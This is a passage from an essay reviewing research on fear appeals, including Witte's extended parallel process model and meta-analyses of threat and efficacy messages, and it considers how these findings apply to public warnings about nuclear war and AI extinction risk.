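The rewards for a smoker include the pleasure of smoking, and the costs of quitting include a few miserable weeks. A message can fail at any of the six terms. For example, a smoker may already dread cancer but expect to gain weight if she quits. A campaign that shows her diseased lungs targets a fear that is already strong enough and doesn't address her concern about weight.

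Stern had already tested something like the coping appraisal. He warned participants that they would hear painful bursts of noise and offered them a painkiller. Some read that it was 95% effective and others that it was much weaker. Taking it meant going without food and drink for one hour or ten. People were more willing to take the pill when it was effective and when the fast was short, which fits the idea of a coping appraisal. Stern had also expected frightened participants with a poor remedy to play down the danger, but they didn't.

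The rewards term works differently for nuclear weapons and AI. The smoker gets the pleasure and runs most of the risk, so campaigners can ask her to weigh one against the other. Someone who believes nuclear weapons have kept the peace sees a reward in keeping them, but the whole country shares it, and she can't give it up on her own. The same is true of someone who hopes AI will cure her illness.

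### When fear takes over

In Rogers's theory, a person with no remedy has little motivation to protect herself. That does not explain why some people respond to a warning with anger or stronger denial of the danger. Fear itself has also nearly disappeared from the theory, which attributes motivation to people's judgments. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) set out to explain these failures with the extended parallel process model. She kept Leventhal's two processes and used Rogers's judgments to predict which would dominate.

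According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a person first appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious and likely to reach her, she becomes afraid and appraises efficacy, meaning both whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could take it (self-efficacy). If she thinks she can avert the danger, danger control dominates and she follows the advice. If she thinks she can't, fear control dominates, and she may respond with defensive avoidance or with reactance, which is anger at a message that seems manipulative. The greater the threat seems, the stronger either response is.

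To illustrate the four combinations, Witte used hazards from earlier research on how the public sees risk.

| Threat | Efficacy | Predicted response | Hazards Witte placed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | None | Saccharin, water fluoridation |
| Low | High | None | Bicycles, home swimming pools |
| High | High | Danger control | Aviation, handguns |
| High | Low | Fear control | Nuclear reactor accidents, fallout from nuclear weapons |

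Radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, is an example of a threat that seems low even though efficacy is high. In 1988 American authorities advised tens of millions of households to test for it. Tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because most thought their own house had less radon than average. Those who believed they had a serious problem at home were more inclined to test.

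The nuclear cell of the table matters most for existential risk. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte interprets this to mean that the authorities talked about threat to people who wanted information about efficacy.

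The model also implies that a message can frighten people too much for the remedy it offers. Witte's critical point is where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. More threat makes people more willing to act until they reach that point, after which they try to manage their fear instead of dealing with the danger. The result resembles Janis's inverted U, but the peak depends on perceived efficacy, which researchers can measure in advance.

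Witte subtracts a person's threat score from their efficacy score to find out which side of the critical point they are on. In one of Witte's examples, someone answers four questions about the threat of AIDS and four about condoms, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Their threat answers add up to 22 and their efficacy answers to 7. The difference is 7 − 22 = −15, so Witte predicts fear control. Another person feels equally threatened but has much more confidence in condoms, with an efficacy score of 23. The difference is then +1, and Witte predicts danger control.

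Subtracting the scores also gives +1 to a person who scores 4 for threat, the lowest possible total, and 5 for efficacy, although by Witte's own account that person should ignore the message. Researchers have to check that the threat score is high before using the formula. In her studies Witte also standardised the scores, measuring each one from the sample average. About half of any sample then gets a negative result, however frightened or calm the sample is as a whole. The formula can therefore rank people within a group, but it can't show whether the group has passed the critical point.

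Witte tested the formula on 40 students who had read a message about AIDS. Those with positive scores had better attitudes to condoms than those with negative scores, but did not have reliably stronger intentions to use them. She called the results preliminary. The formula also assumes that threat and efficacy interact, so that the same threat helps when efficacy is high and harms when it is low. Shen and Dillard report that pooled experiments have not supported this assumption.

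### A warning about AI, with and without something to do

A schoolteacher reads an article arguing that AI may kill everyone within ten years, and finds it convincing. On Witte's scale, she answers 7 to both severity questions and 5 to both susceptibility questions, which add up to a threat score of 24.

In one version, the article stops there. Witte thinks that when a message offers no remedy, people rely on what they already believe. The teacher has never heard of anything that would help and has no influence over AI companies. She answers 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the efficacy questions, which gives 6 − 24 = −18. The model predicts that she will look for a reason to think the author is a crank or avoid the next article on the subject.

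Some warnings state that nothing can be done. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that experimenters have generally treated such statements as equivalent to offering no remedy. They may be worse, because a reader who already believes in arms control can supply her own remedy when a warning offers none, but may lose that belief if the warning calls every treaty useless.

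In a second version, the article adds that parliament will vote in the spring on a bill to stop companies from training more powerful systems until outside inspectors have found them safe. Other countries have agreed to pass the same law. Forty thousand people have joined the campaign for it, several members of parliament have changed sides after meeting campaigners, and there is a meeting in the teacher's town on Thursday at seven. She thinks the law would work and gives the response efficacy questions 6 each. She is free on Thursday, so she gives the self-efficacy questions 7 and 6. Her score is 25 − 24 = +1, and the model predicts that she will go. The time and place also give her a specific plan for acting, as Leventhal's map did.

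If a more vivid article raised both of her susceptibility answers to 7, her threat score would be 28 and the result would be −3. The subtraction therefore predicts that she would stay at home if the danger felt more real to her. With threat at its maximum, even complete confidence in the law and in herself would raise the result only to zero. This implies that nobody who is fully convinced of the danger of extinction ever campaigns against it, which is false. Witte's scores are more useful for keeping track of the argument than as a measurement, because threat and efficacy points have no common unit.

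### Where collective efficacy comes in

The second version of the example assumes that the teacher's confidence in the law carries over to the meeting. She gave the response efficacy questions a 6 because she was thinking of the law, but the article asked her to attend a meeting, which will not stop a company from training anything if she is the only person there. If she had doubted that enough other people would campaign, she might have given 2 to each question about whether going would help. Her score would then have been 17 − 24 = −7. The prediction would have changed even if her fear, her confidence in the law and her free Thursday had stayed the same.

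Using a condom is both the recommended action and what removes the danger. With AI or nuclear war, a person might be asked to attend a meeting in support of a law, but it is the law that is meant to remove the danger. Witte's term self-efficacy concerns whether the person can get to the meeting, and response efficacy, if we apply it to the law, concerns whether the law would work. Neither covers whether people campaigning together could get the law passed, which is a question of collective efficacy. A survey should therefore ask about the last two separately, for example "Would this law make AI safer?" and "If people like you campaigned together for this law, could they get it passed?"

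Without this term, the model can misclassify the behaviour that campaigners most want. Witte suggests that people living next to a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying the risk, by ignoring the reactor or through "angry protests". Counting anger as a defence makes sense for a personal health risk, because anger at a leaflet about AIDS does not protect anyone from the disease, but a protest can close a reactor. The same march could be fear control for someone who joins it to relieve their feelings and danger control for someone who expects it to change the government's mind. Researchers who record only that people marched, or only that they were angry, cannot tell which of the two they observed.

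Collective efficacy is not always enough to make an individual act. Suppose that 10,000 calls to senators would give a treaty a 20% chance of passing, and that the treaty would cut the risk of nuclear war from 10% to 6%. Together the callers reduce the risk by 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points. Divided equally, that is 0.00008 points per caller, far too little to make anyone feel safer. A person could believe firmly in the campaign and still think it will do just as well without her. Telling people that thousands have already joined may encourage this thought, although it also makes success look more likely.

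The benefit is much larger if she also counts other people's lives. If the war would kill a billion people, a two-minute phone call that cuts its probability by 0.00008 percentage points saves 800 lives on average. Theories of self-protection leave this out because they define the threat as harm to the person addressed. Campaigners might do better to appeal to readers' concern for others than to their concern for their own safety. But Slovic's experiments on psychic numbing suggest that readers are unlikely to feel that 800 statistical lives are real people.

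The group that has to act together may also be larger than the message's audience. American voters could be confident of winning a pause in AI development at home and still think it useless for the reason Vance gave, that China might not pause. A message to them would have to make cooperation believable among governments as well as among citizens, and a larger turnout at a public meeting is evidence only of cooperation among citizens.

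## What the combined experiments show

In Witte's model, a frightening message can backfire on people who see no remedy, and in Janis's, a very frightening message persuades less than a moderately frightening one. An experiment on a hundred students can rarely show whether either model is right, because chance and the choice of message affect its result too much. Researchers therefore use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

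### The average and the spread around it

Tannenbaum and colleagues considered 430 reports and kept 127, which supplied their 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Their average effect was 0.29, with a 95% interval (the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well) from 0.22 to 0.35, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. They found no sign that unfavourable results were missing, although they requested further statistics for 39 articles and got usable ones for only three.

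Their combined score mixes three outcomes. Melanie Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation on the same samples separates them, with average effects of 0.23 on attitudes, 0.31 on intentions and 0.27 on behaviour. The average for behaviour is close to the other two, although Leventhal's tetanus experiment might have suggested a much smaller one. But only 70 samples measured behaviour, and the interval for that average runs from 0.13 to 0.42. The three averages also come from largely different experiments, and researchers may tend to measure behaviour where it is easy to change, for instance by asking people to sign up for a course.

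The messages frightened people more than they persuaded them, so a film-maker who hears an audience gasp has good evidence of fear but little evidence of persuasion. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation, while persuasion rose by 0.30. The gap looks wider for warnings to drivers. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined experiments on such warnings and found a very large effect on fear, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. Yet the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected show an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, with an interval that includes zero.

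Effects also vary widely between studies, from −1.57 in an experiment on smokers to 3.01 in one on a vaccine against human papillomavirus. Q, a standard measure of this spread, was 1,287, when it would be about 247 if every message had the same true effect. About 70 of the 248 samples moved away from the message's advice. Chance produces many such results in small experiments, and by the dissertation's count only 12 samples showed a statistically significant backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but this finding concerns averages across whole categories, such as all messages without a remedy, and does not guarantee that any particular message will help.

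### What the more effective messages had in common

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, as the last row of the table shows. The other rows compare frightening messages with milder ones or with no message.

| Kind of message | Average effect (d) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
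| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |
| High against moderate depicted fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

An efficacy statement is any assurance that the recommended action works or that the audience can carry it out. Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one. In an earlier meta-analysis, Witte and Allen (2000) concluded that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" such assurances. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without them suggests that "only" is too strong. But it does not show that fear appeals influence people who think nothing can be done, because many participants must already have known a remedy,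 just as a smoker already knows that quitting would protect her lungs.

Fear appeals also have twice as large an effect on one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as on repeated ones, such as exercising every week. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants people to ring a senator once, but less so for anyone who wants them to campaign for years. However, neither comparison is itself an experiment. Studies weren't randomly assigned to recommend vaccination or flossing, for example, and those actions differ in more than how often people have to do them.

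The last row is a direct test of Janis's inverted U. Earlier meta-analyses had found that more fear persuades better, but they included experiments with only two levels of fear, and one team's "moderate" message may be as mild as another's "low" one. Tannenbaum and colleagues used only experiments that compared at least three levels. They found no difference between high and moderate fear, and suggest that persuasion stops rising once a message is moderately frightening. With 21 samples, this is only a best guess. The interval is wide enough that going from moderate to high fear could raise or lower persuasion by nearly as much as an average fear appeal raises it.

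Text did somewhat better than pictures and video, but the intervals overlap, so the team does not treat the difference as real. In the dissertation, Tannenbaum also compared messages with and without vivid imagery, and both had an average effect of about 0.31. This is weaker evidence than Blondé and Girandola's experiments, which compared vivid and dull versions of one message, because Tannenbaum's vivid and plain messages came from different studies on different subjects. Still, neither comparison supports the expectation that a film will persuade much better than a well-written leaflet.

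What a message stresses may matter more than its imagery. Messages that stressed severity alone had an average effect of 0.23, while those that stressed susceptibility averaged about 0.4, whether or not they also stressed severity. Few people need persuading that extinction would be bad, so a campaigner might gain more by arguing that it could happen in the audience's lifetime. But only 20 samples received messages that stressed susceptibility alone, and the interval for their average effect runs from 0.08 to 0.79.

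### Why other reviewers reached the opposite conclusion

Some psychologists read much the same literature and concluded that fear appeals seldom work. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied the threat and the efficacy of the response independently of each other, which left six studies.

An invented example shows why they were so strict. Suppose that half of an audience trusts the remedy and half doubts it. After a mild message, 20% of the trusting half and 10% of the doubting half take the recommended action. After a frightening message, 36% and 4% do. The share of the whole audience that acts rises from 15% to 20%. A researcher who records only the total will report that the frightening message worked, although it made the doubting half less likely to act. To discover this, she has to vary efficacy as well as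 threat and compare all four combinations.

A researcher also has to measure behaviour, not just intentions. An analyst can use hundreds of samples to study whether frightening messages persuade on average, but most of them fail one of these requirements, leaving very few for studying whether fear changes the behaviour of people who doubt the remedy.

The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Bigsby and Albarracín report that Peters and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 on behaviour when efficacy was high, and an overall effect of 0.11 that was not distinguishable from zero. Tannenbaum's estimate of 0.27 for behaviour falls between these figures. The null result is weak evidence that there is no overall effect, because it rests on only a handful of studies, too few to rule out a modest one.

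Five years later, Kok, Peters, Kessels and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, attacked the whole practice of using fear appeals. They wrote that the belief that people will change once confronted with the harm they are doing is "only true under specific, rare circumstances". They were thinking particularly of smokers, many of whom doubt that they can quit. On this view, a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet gives those smokers a reason to look away.

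Their article drew seven published commentaries. Brewer, Hall and Noar pointed to evidence that pictorial warnings on cigarette packets increase quitting, and White and Albarracín answered that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), Malouff accepted the value of experiments but disputed the critics' standard of proof. Defenders can also point to the average effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement. The critics can fairly reply that the audience for such a message may already have a strong sense of efficacy.

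Research since then has added little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, recorded whether people got vaccinated. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many had the shot. This resembles Leventhal's result from half a century earlier, but two null results about one vaccine are weak evidence for a general rule.

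The two camps agree that a frightening message has at best a small effect on people with little sense of efficacy, unless something also raises that sense. They disagree about whether the effect is small, absent or negative. A low sense of efficacy is probably the usual case for existential risk, since many people who hear about nuclear war or AI takeover doubt that anything they do could matter.

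### Which assurances help

Efficacy messages can assure people that an action works or that they are able to take it. Witte and Allen found the two kinds of assurance roughly equally useful, with respective effects of 0.34 and 0.35 on intentions and 0.26 and 0.25 on behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín re-examined the question using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, leaving out attitudes. Their average effect of 0.31 is close to Tannenbaum's, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because only 15 of the comparisons were additions to the earlier collection. Their check for publication bias also starts from a lower average, 0.25.

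Only positive information about response efficacy, such as a statement that a vaccine prevents tetanus, reliably strengthened a fear appeal. Messages that included it had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages with no information about whether the action works. Information about self-efficacy made no difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without).

For a campaigner with one minute, this would mean explaining why the treaty would work rather than how easy it is to ring the senator. But the evidence is limited, despite the number of comparisons. Only one of the 84 reports in the analysis varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. That experiment was about exercise, and only about forty people received each version of the message. Bigsby and Albarracín also suggest that the self-efficacy statements may have been too weak. A sentence like "It'll be easy, don't worry"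 may leave a reader as doubtful as before.

An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014) supports that explanation. They examined programmes meant to make people feel more at risk, and checked whether participants' beliefs about efficacy had risen. Programmes that raised response efficacy alone had an advantage of 0.38 over those that did not. Programmes that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an advantage of 0.98 over those that raised neither. Each figure rests on only seven or eight studies, but if they are right, self-efficacy does matter, and telling people that they can do something is a poor way to make them believe it. Leventhal's map and timetable may have worked better because they solved a practical problem.

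Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that kept a message's frightening content the same and varied its assurances about efficacy, which tests the effect of those assurances more cleanly. Positive assurances raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 on average, more than twice the effect of fear appeals themselves. But some of the comparison messages disparaged the remedy, so part of the difference may arise because those messages discouraged people, rather than because the assurances encouraged them.

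The same analysis offers some evidence on whether hopeless messages backfire. In 17 comparisons, the frightening message cast doubt on its own recommendation, for example by warning that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. These messages still had an average effect of 0.23, no worse than messages that said nothing about whether the action works. In 10 comparisons, the message called the action difficult, and the average effect was 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from zero. On this evidence, a gloomy message is more likely to be weak than harmful. Bigsby and Albarracín warn that few researchers have tested such messages, probably because many consider it unethical to talk people out of protecting themselves. They also think researchers may have written the frightening versions more persuasively in other ways.

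### From tetanus shots to treaties

Nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects other than existential risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues classified 245 samples by whether their topic concerned health, and 202 did. The category closest to existential risk, "environment/society", contains 13 samples and has an average effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Taken at face value, this effect is only slightly below the overall average.

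Bigsby and Albarracín give a much lower estimate for environmental messages, 0.06 from 11 comparisons, while their estimate for cancer messages is 0.55 from 16 comparisons. Tannenbaum's estimates differ slightly in the opposite direction, with 0.24 for environment and society and 0.16 for cancer prevention. Because the two analyses share most of their studies, this much disagreement suggests that topic averages are unstable. They therefore don't establish that fear works when the danger is to one's own body and fails when it is to the planet.

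Part of the explanation is that Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes. They also adjusted each topic's average for the kind of efficacy information in its messages, so 0.06 comes from a statistical model and is not a simple average of 11 results. In their regression, the gap between cancer and the environment shrinks from 0.49 to about 0.28. The published interval for the environment, 0.02 to 0.11, is also too narrow to believe. With 2,228 participants in two equal groups, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 0.08 on either side, and differences between the studies would widen it further.

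The choice of estimate matters in practice. On the earlier scale of support for a treaty, where one standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 0.24 would raise support by 4.8 points and an effect of 0.06 by 1.2 points.

What a message can promise is a better reason than the topic averages to expect a smaller effect for existential risk. A message about tetanus can truthfully promise that the recommended action works, and that promise is the only ingredient that Bigsby and Albarracín found reliably useful. A leaflet about nuclear war has to appeal to collective efficacy instead. Neither meta-analysis coded messages for collective efficacy, so these experiments don't show whether such an appeal strengthens a warning as much as a promise that the vaccine works.

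The combined experiments also provide little evidence on whether people respond differently to a threat that they share with others. In one experiment from Tannenbaum's collection (Powell, 1965), the effect on attitudes was −0.52 when the message threatened the listener, 0.84 when it threatened his family and 0.01 when it threatened the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than thirty men and can easily be wrong by 0.7 in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to justify advising campaigners to talk about people's children and avoid talking about the country.

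The audience's existing views on a subject may matter as much as whom the danger threatens. Smart and Fejer (1974), also in the collection, gave young people frightening messages about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana messages had almost no effect on the intentions of users (−0.17) or non-users (−0.05), while the message about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. People had heard plenty about marijuana but nothing about the fictional drug, so they had no reason to argue with the warning about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why their stories changed attitudes to satellite security more than attitudes to science funding. A warning about an unfamiliar way in which AI could cause a catastrophe might therefore move people more than another warning about nuclear war, at least until politicians and companies begin to argue about it in public.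 Unlike a warning about tetanus, a proposal to scrap missiles or pause AI development soon meets opponents who have frightening stories of their own.

The participants were also unlike a national electorate. Their average age was about 23, and 145 of the samples were made up of university students. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.34 on students and 0.14 on samples from the general population. The intervals overlap, so Tannenbaum and colleagues do not count this as a difference, but the lower figure is for the people a public campaign would have to reach. The effect was also larger in samples with more women, and the researchers estimate that it would be about 0.3 higher in an all-female audience than in an all-male one. Participants in 194 of the 244 samples with a known delay answered the researchers' questions on the day they received the message, whereas a parliamentary vote may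 be months away.

A warning about existential risk could be more effective than the average health message because campaigners can ask for a single action and many people have never heard a detailed account of the danger. But such a warning usually lacks the private benefit and proven remedy that a health message can offer, and the averages don't show how much those two features contribute. It is reasonable to expect a typical warning to have an effect between zero and 0.25 on the day of the message, though results vary enough between studies that some warnings will fall outside this range.

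Most experiments in this field were too small to distinguish an effect of 0.24 from one of 0.06. The average sample in Tannenbaum's collection had 110 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, researchers need about 270 people in each of two groups, and for an effect of 0.06 they need about 4,400 in each.

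## When frightening messages produce distress or disengagement

Frightening messages rarely backfire on average, but the average can hide several kinds of failure. A schoolteacher who reads that AI may kill everyone within ten years might decide that the author is a crank and skip the next article (defensive avoidance). She might resent being told that she must go to a campaign meeting, and stay away because of it (reactance). She might accept the whole argument and conclude that nobody can prevent the disaster (fatalism). Or she might sleep badly for a week without changing her opinions.

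Critics of alarming messages often call all four reactions a backfire, but researchers need different measures to detect them.

| Reaction | What a researcher can record |
|---|---|
| Defensive avoidance | Refusing more information, or rating the danger lower than people whom it does not concern |
| Reactance | Anger at the message, and the objections a reader writes down |
| Fatalism | Agreement that it is too late to do anything |
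| Distress without a change of view | Higher anxiety alongside unchanged attitudes and intentions |

### Avoidance, reactance and fatalism

In a 1992 experiment on avoidance, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken gave coffee drinkers and non-drinkers a report linking coffee to an illness. The two groups were matched on how far they already believed in the link, but afterwards the coffee drinkers believed in it less than the non-drinkers did. The coffee drinkers had paid attention to the report but read its threatening passages in a biased way. This suggests that a campaign can hold people's attention and still fail to persuade them. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to be coffee drinkers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Extinction threatens everyone, so a study of it would have to compare people who have more to give up, such as AI engineers, with people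 who have less, such as teachers.

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom is being restricted try to restore it, for example by doing what they have just been told not to do. He called this reactance. A warning can provoke reactance and still work, so an audience's anger is weak evidence that it has failed. In a trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016, 2,149 American smokers carried cigarette packs with either pictorial or text-only warnings for four weeks. The pictures provoked more reactance, but 40% of the smokers who had them tried to quit, compared with 34% of those who had text.

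Fatalism is harder to study experimentally. The nearest experiments vary how much hope a message offers. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, 555 smokers saw more or less frightening messages. Fear strengthened intentions by 0.81 standard deviations when the message also stressed efficacy, and had no effect (−0.01) when it did not. An experiment by Smalec and Klingle found a larger contrast, with an effect of 1.40 when the message stressed efficacy and −0.60 when it did not, but each figure comes from only 22 people, so chance could easily account for the apparent backfire. Both experiments also show only what happens when a message offers little hope, which is different from a settled belief that it is too late.

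People who believe climate change is beyond control are not necessarily distressed. Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio (2026), in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, analysed answers given about six years apart by a British panel of 34,318 people. Those who held this belief reported more distress at the time but less strain at the later survey, though both associations were tiny. Still, the findings are a reason to ask about fatalism directly, because a survey that measures only fear could miss people who have calmly given up.

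### More anxiety, same intentions

*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on distress, conducted early in the pandemic with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Everyone read the same four recommendations: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask, and isolate after exposure to the virus. The researchers randomly assigned each person a message that stressed either how much they had to lose by ignoring the advice (a loss frame) or how much they had to gain by following it (a gain frame).

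| Outcome | Effect of the loss frame (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| Support for stronger government measures | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Choosing to receive more information | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

Average anxiety was 2.58 on a five-point scale in the loss group and 2.30 in the gain group. The last row of the table, the share of participants who wanted more information, also measures avoidance. About three quarters wanted more, and the loss frame lowered that share by only 1.2 percentage points, so the loss frame drove very few people away.

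Dorison and colleagues did not record whether anyone wore a mask or stayed at home, so the experiment shows that intentions did not change, but not whether behaviour did. Intentions already averaged 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for them to rise, and the frames differed only mildly. In the fear-appeal experiments that measured fear, a rise of one standard deviation in fear accompanied a rise of 0.30 in persuasion. At that rate, a rise of 0.25 in anxiety should raise persuasion by 0.075 (0.25 × 0.30), which is only just outside the interval for intentions. The result therefore conflicts less with the pooled experiments than it first appears to. It is good evidence that a small change of wording can make people more anxious while barely changing their intentions, but weak evidence about the effects of much more frightening messages.

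Experiments on climate change have found a similar pattern. *Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) combines eight studies with 819 participants, mostly students in Salzburg. Some read findings about the effects of climate change, such as rising seas, and others read neutral facts. The climate findings made people feel worse but did not change their intentions to save energy, travel differently or otherwise protect the environment. People who felt worse did not have stronger intentions. In a further experiment with 135 people, the researchers asked some participants to intensify their feelings while reading, which increased their negative feelings but did not significantly strengthen their intentions.

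Six of the eight datasets were previously unpublished, which suggests that other teams may hold similar null results. But with about 410 people in each group, the combined studies could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.2. The distress was also mild, unlike the depressive reactions that researchers looked for after *The Day After*. In one study, with scores rescaled to 0–1, negative feelings averaged 0.29 among people who read about effects 75 years away, 0.26 among those who read about effects 15 years away, and 0.21 in the comparison group.

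### Numbness and the fear of death

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a different explanation for why people who know of a terrible danger may do nothing about it. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many recalled that they had soon stopped feeling anything, although they could see the dead and dying around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing, a shutting down of emotion that protects the mind from more than it can bear. He later argued that people living under the threat of nuclear weapons numb themselves too. Slovic borrowed the term for the way feelings fail to grow with the number of victims, which can happen even when a person has no need to protect herself.

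Lifton based his account of the survivors on what they told him. His extension of that account to everyone else is harder to test, because a person who feels nothing about nuclear weapons may be numb or may have other things on her mind. A film-maker who uses more vivid images might reach someone who has never thought about the subject, but might also give someone who is already overwhelmed another reason to shut down. Lifton still wanted people to confront what the weapons would do.

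Terror management theory makes more testable predictions. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, who developed it in the 1980s, proposed that people control their fear of death by believing that they are valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. The theory predicts that someone just reminded of death will first try to dismiss the thought, perhaps by telling herself that she is healthy. Later, when she is no longer thinking about death, she will defend her self-esteem and her culture's values more strongly. Extinction would destroy the culture as well as the person, so the theory seems to predict especially strong defences against warnings about extinction.

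Those defences could push policy attitudes the wrong way. In a 2006 experiment by Pyszczynski and colleagues, thinking about their own death made conservative American students, but not liberal ones, more supportive of extreme military force, including nuclear weapons. But a later multi-laboratory project failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic effects, in which Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred an essayist who praised their country over one who criticised it. That failure is a reason to doubt the military result too until someone repeats it.

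Tannenbaum and colleagues tested what terror management theory implies for fear appeals. According to the theory, a message that mentions death should work better if following its advice gives people a source of self-esteem, as dieting does for some, and worse if it takes one away, as giving up tanning does. Of the fear appeals they examined, 89 used the word "death".

| Recommended behaviour | Message mentions death | Message does not |
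|---|---|---|
| Adds to self-esteem | 0.39 (15 samples) | 0.22 (23 samples) |
| Removes a source of self-esteem | −0.11 (18 samples) | 0.48 (6 samples) |

The team concluded that the results did not support the theory, because the 95% intervals overlap within each row. But the averages do fall in the predicted order, and two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the averages is larger than chance would usually produce. In the bottom row the gap is 0.59, and the published intervals imply a margin of error for that gap of roughly 0.56 either way. The team also reports that a second method of analysis gave the same results. With only six samples in one cell, the test is too weak to confirm the theory or rule it out.

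The theory also predicts that messages mentioning death will work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought away. The average effect of these messages was 0.16 on the same day, 0.79 one to fourteen days later and 0.35 after that. The 0.79 comes from only five samples and has an interval from 0.21 to 1.37, so the team again found no reliable difference. The team also could not test the full theory, in which delay and self-esteem work together, because four of the twelve combinations it requires had no studies.

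Individual experiments do not settle the matter. In one by Ben-Ari and colleagues, a message mentioning death worked better on men who did not base their self-esteem on driving (an effect of 1.06) than on men who did (0.08), as the theory predicts. In their second experiment, such a message worked better on men who did base their self-esteem on driving (0.20) than on men who did not (−0.76). Each figure comes from fewer than thirty men.

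### Does one worry displace another?

Even a warning that frightens people usefully might do harm by making them care less about another danger. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so concern about one threat displaces concern about another. Studies of the recession that began in 2008 gave this some support, since concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States as the economy got worse.

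*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents before and during the pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before, and on the fourth the fall was very small (d = 0.09). During a lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

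In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell in the United States, Italy and China as worry about COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They therefore distinguished between attention, which may be limited, and worry, which may not be. This distinction matters for polls that let each person name only one "most important problem". In those polls, more answers of "the pandemic" must mean fewer of something else, even if everyone is as worried about the climate as before.

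The best evidence on the other side is *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), which covers nearly 24 million tweets. Those about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, most clearly in 2020 and less so in the next two years. But different people may have been tweeting about the climate during a surge. If the most anxious had switched to tweeting about the virus, the average climate tweet would have become calmer even if no one worried less about the climate.

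Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, studied a much more severe crisis, the war in Ukraine, using a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 people there. Of those who said the war had changed their life completely, 56% were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 40% of those who reported a significant but smaller impact and 44% of those who reported relatively little. The worst-affected people worried more, whereas a finite pool of worry implies they would worry less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some people choose the most extreme answer to every question, and bad weather is more dangerous to someone whose power supply has been bombed.

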